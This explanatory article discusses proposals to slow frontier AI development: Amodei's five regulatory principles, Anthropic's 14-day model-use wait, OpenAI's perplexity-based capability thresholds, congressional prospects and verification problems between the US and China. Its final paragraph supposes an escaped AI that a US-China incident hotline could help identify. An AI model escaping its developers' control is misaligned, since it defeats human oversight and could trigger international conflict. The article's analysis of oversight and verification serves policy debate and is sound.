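On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI, but he still thought a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the details, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives the length of the proposed wait.

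| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Labs assess every frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Agencies or licensed testers examine models, and government can block a release or a training run |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check safety practices, as bank supervisors do |
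| Speed limit | A lab waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to build better ones |
| Pacing | Models can't pass set levels of capability without matching safety and security |

In September, Amodei also considered capping the compute that labs use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a lab can get past them sooner by making its models safer, whereas a cap would only slow it down. Thresholds are harder to enforce, though, because an inspector can count chips but has to rely on tests to judge what a model can do.

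Putting these principles into law would answer several of the objections above. The government would set the limits, so labs wouldn't be conspiring. It could also bind companies that didn't want to cooperate, which was the reason Amodei gave in September for preferring regulation. Karpf's objection to evaluators would also be much weaker if they were sent in by law.

Anthropic immediately adopted its own speed limit, a wait before using new models for AI research, but set it at 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interpreted the shorter wait as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps each model out of AI research for 12 per cent of the time before its replacement arrives, and a 90-day wait for 75 per cent.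 The lab can keep using its older models meanwhile, so even the longer wait wouldn't stop progress. But METR had found that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so a wait long enough to matter would slow its progress considerably. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI thinks the most promising basis for the thresholds is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average,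 as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

An agreement could use a score for how well a model predicts text more easily than a vague phrase like "dangerous capabilities". But labs would all have to use the same text and method, and keep the text out of their training data. Models with similar scores may also differ in how dangerous they are, depending on their tools and training.

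OpenAI said it would publish its perplexity results over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. It also complained that it had to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. Publishing might encourage other labs to publish their results too, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, information about how close rivals are can make a race more dangerous. Parekh notes that OpenAI proposed no enforcement or role for government, so its plan would leave labs with the competition problem that the law Amodei proposes would remove.

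### Will Congress act?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new session. Trump, who has favoured letting companies police themselves, would have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto.

Supporters of regulation also disagree with one another. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports Amodei's principles but doubts that they would constrain companies enough. He points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate one as its real policy. A company that treated the new risk assessments as paperwork could satisfy the law without becoming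 more careful.

Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and offers his principles to states and other countries as well. State action may be more realistic while Washington is divided. It could also help with the competition problem, because federal competition law generally doesn't apply to conduct that a state requires and actively supervises. A lab might move its work elsewhere, though that would be difficult if California and New York both had such laws.

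### Agreement across borders

China's public response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. The *Global Times*, a state-owned newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety but also wants to keep American controls on chip exports, and he supports three bills to tighten them.

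Export controls make it easier for American labs to slow down, because they help preserve a lead, but they can also make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed. If the Americans worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of progress and still be three months ahead. After 18 months at half speed, the lead would be gone. It would last longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American advances, and thezvi thinks that China is further from advancing the frontier itself than Amodei suggests. But a Chinese official who sees the United States restricting chips while proposing a joint slowdown could reasonably suspect that the slowdown is also meant to preserve the American lead.

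Verification is harder between countries than within one. American labs can admit evaluators from METR, and American courts can order the labs to hand over documents. China is unlikely to let an American nonprofit work inside its leading AI companies, and the United States is just as unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Satellites could spot new data centres, but not a secret training run on existing chips. AI Futures Project's earlier plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. Domestic rules would at least give American inspectors practice at checking a slowdown before a treaty depended on their work.

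Amodei welcomed White House moves in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is a smaller step than an agreement to slow down, since neither government would have to limit its AI development. But a hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI for a deliberate attack, and it would let each see whether the other reports its accidents promptly.
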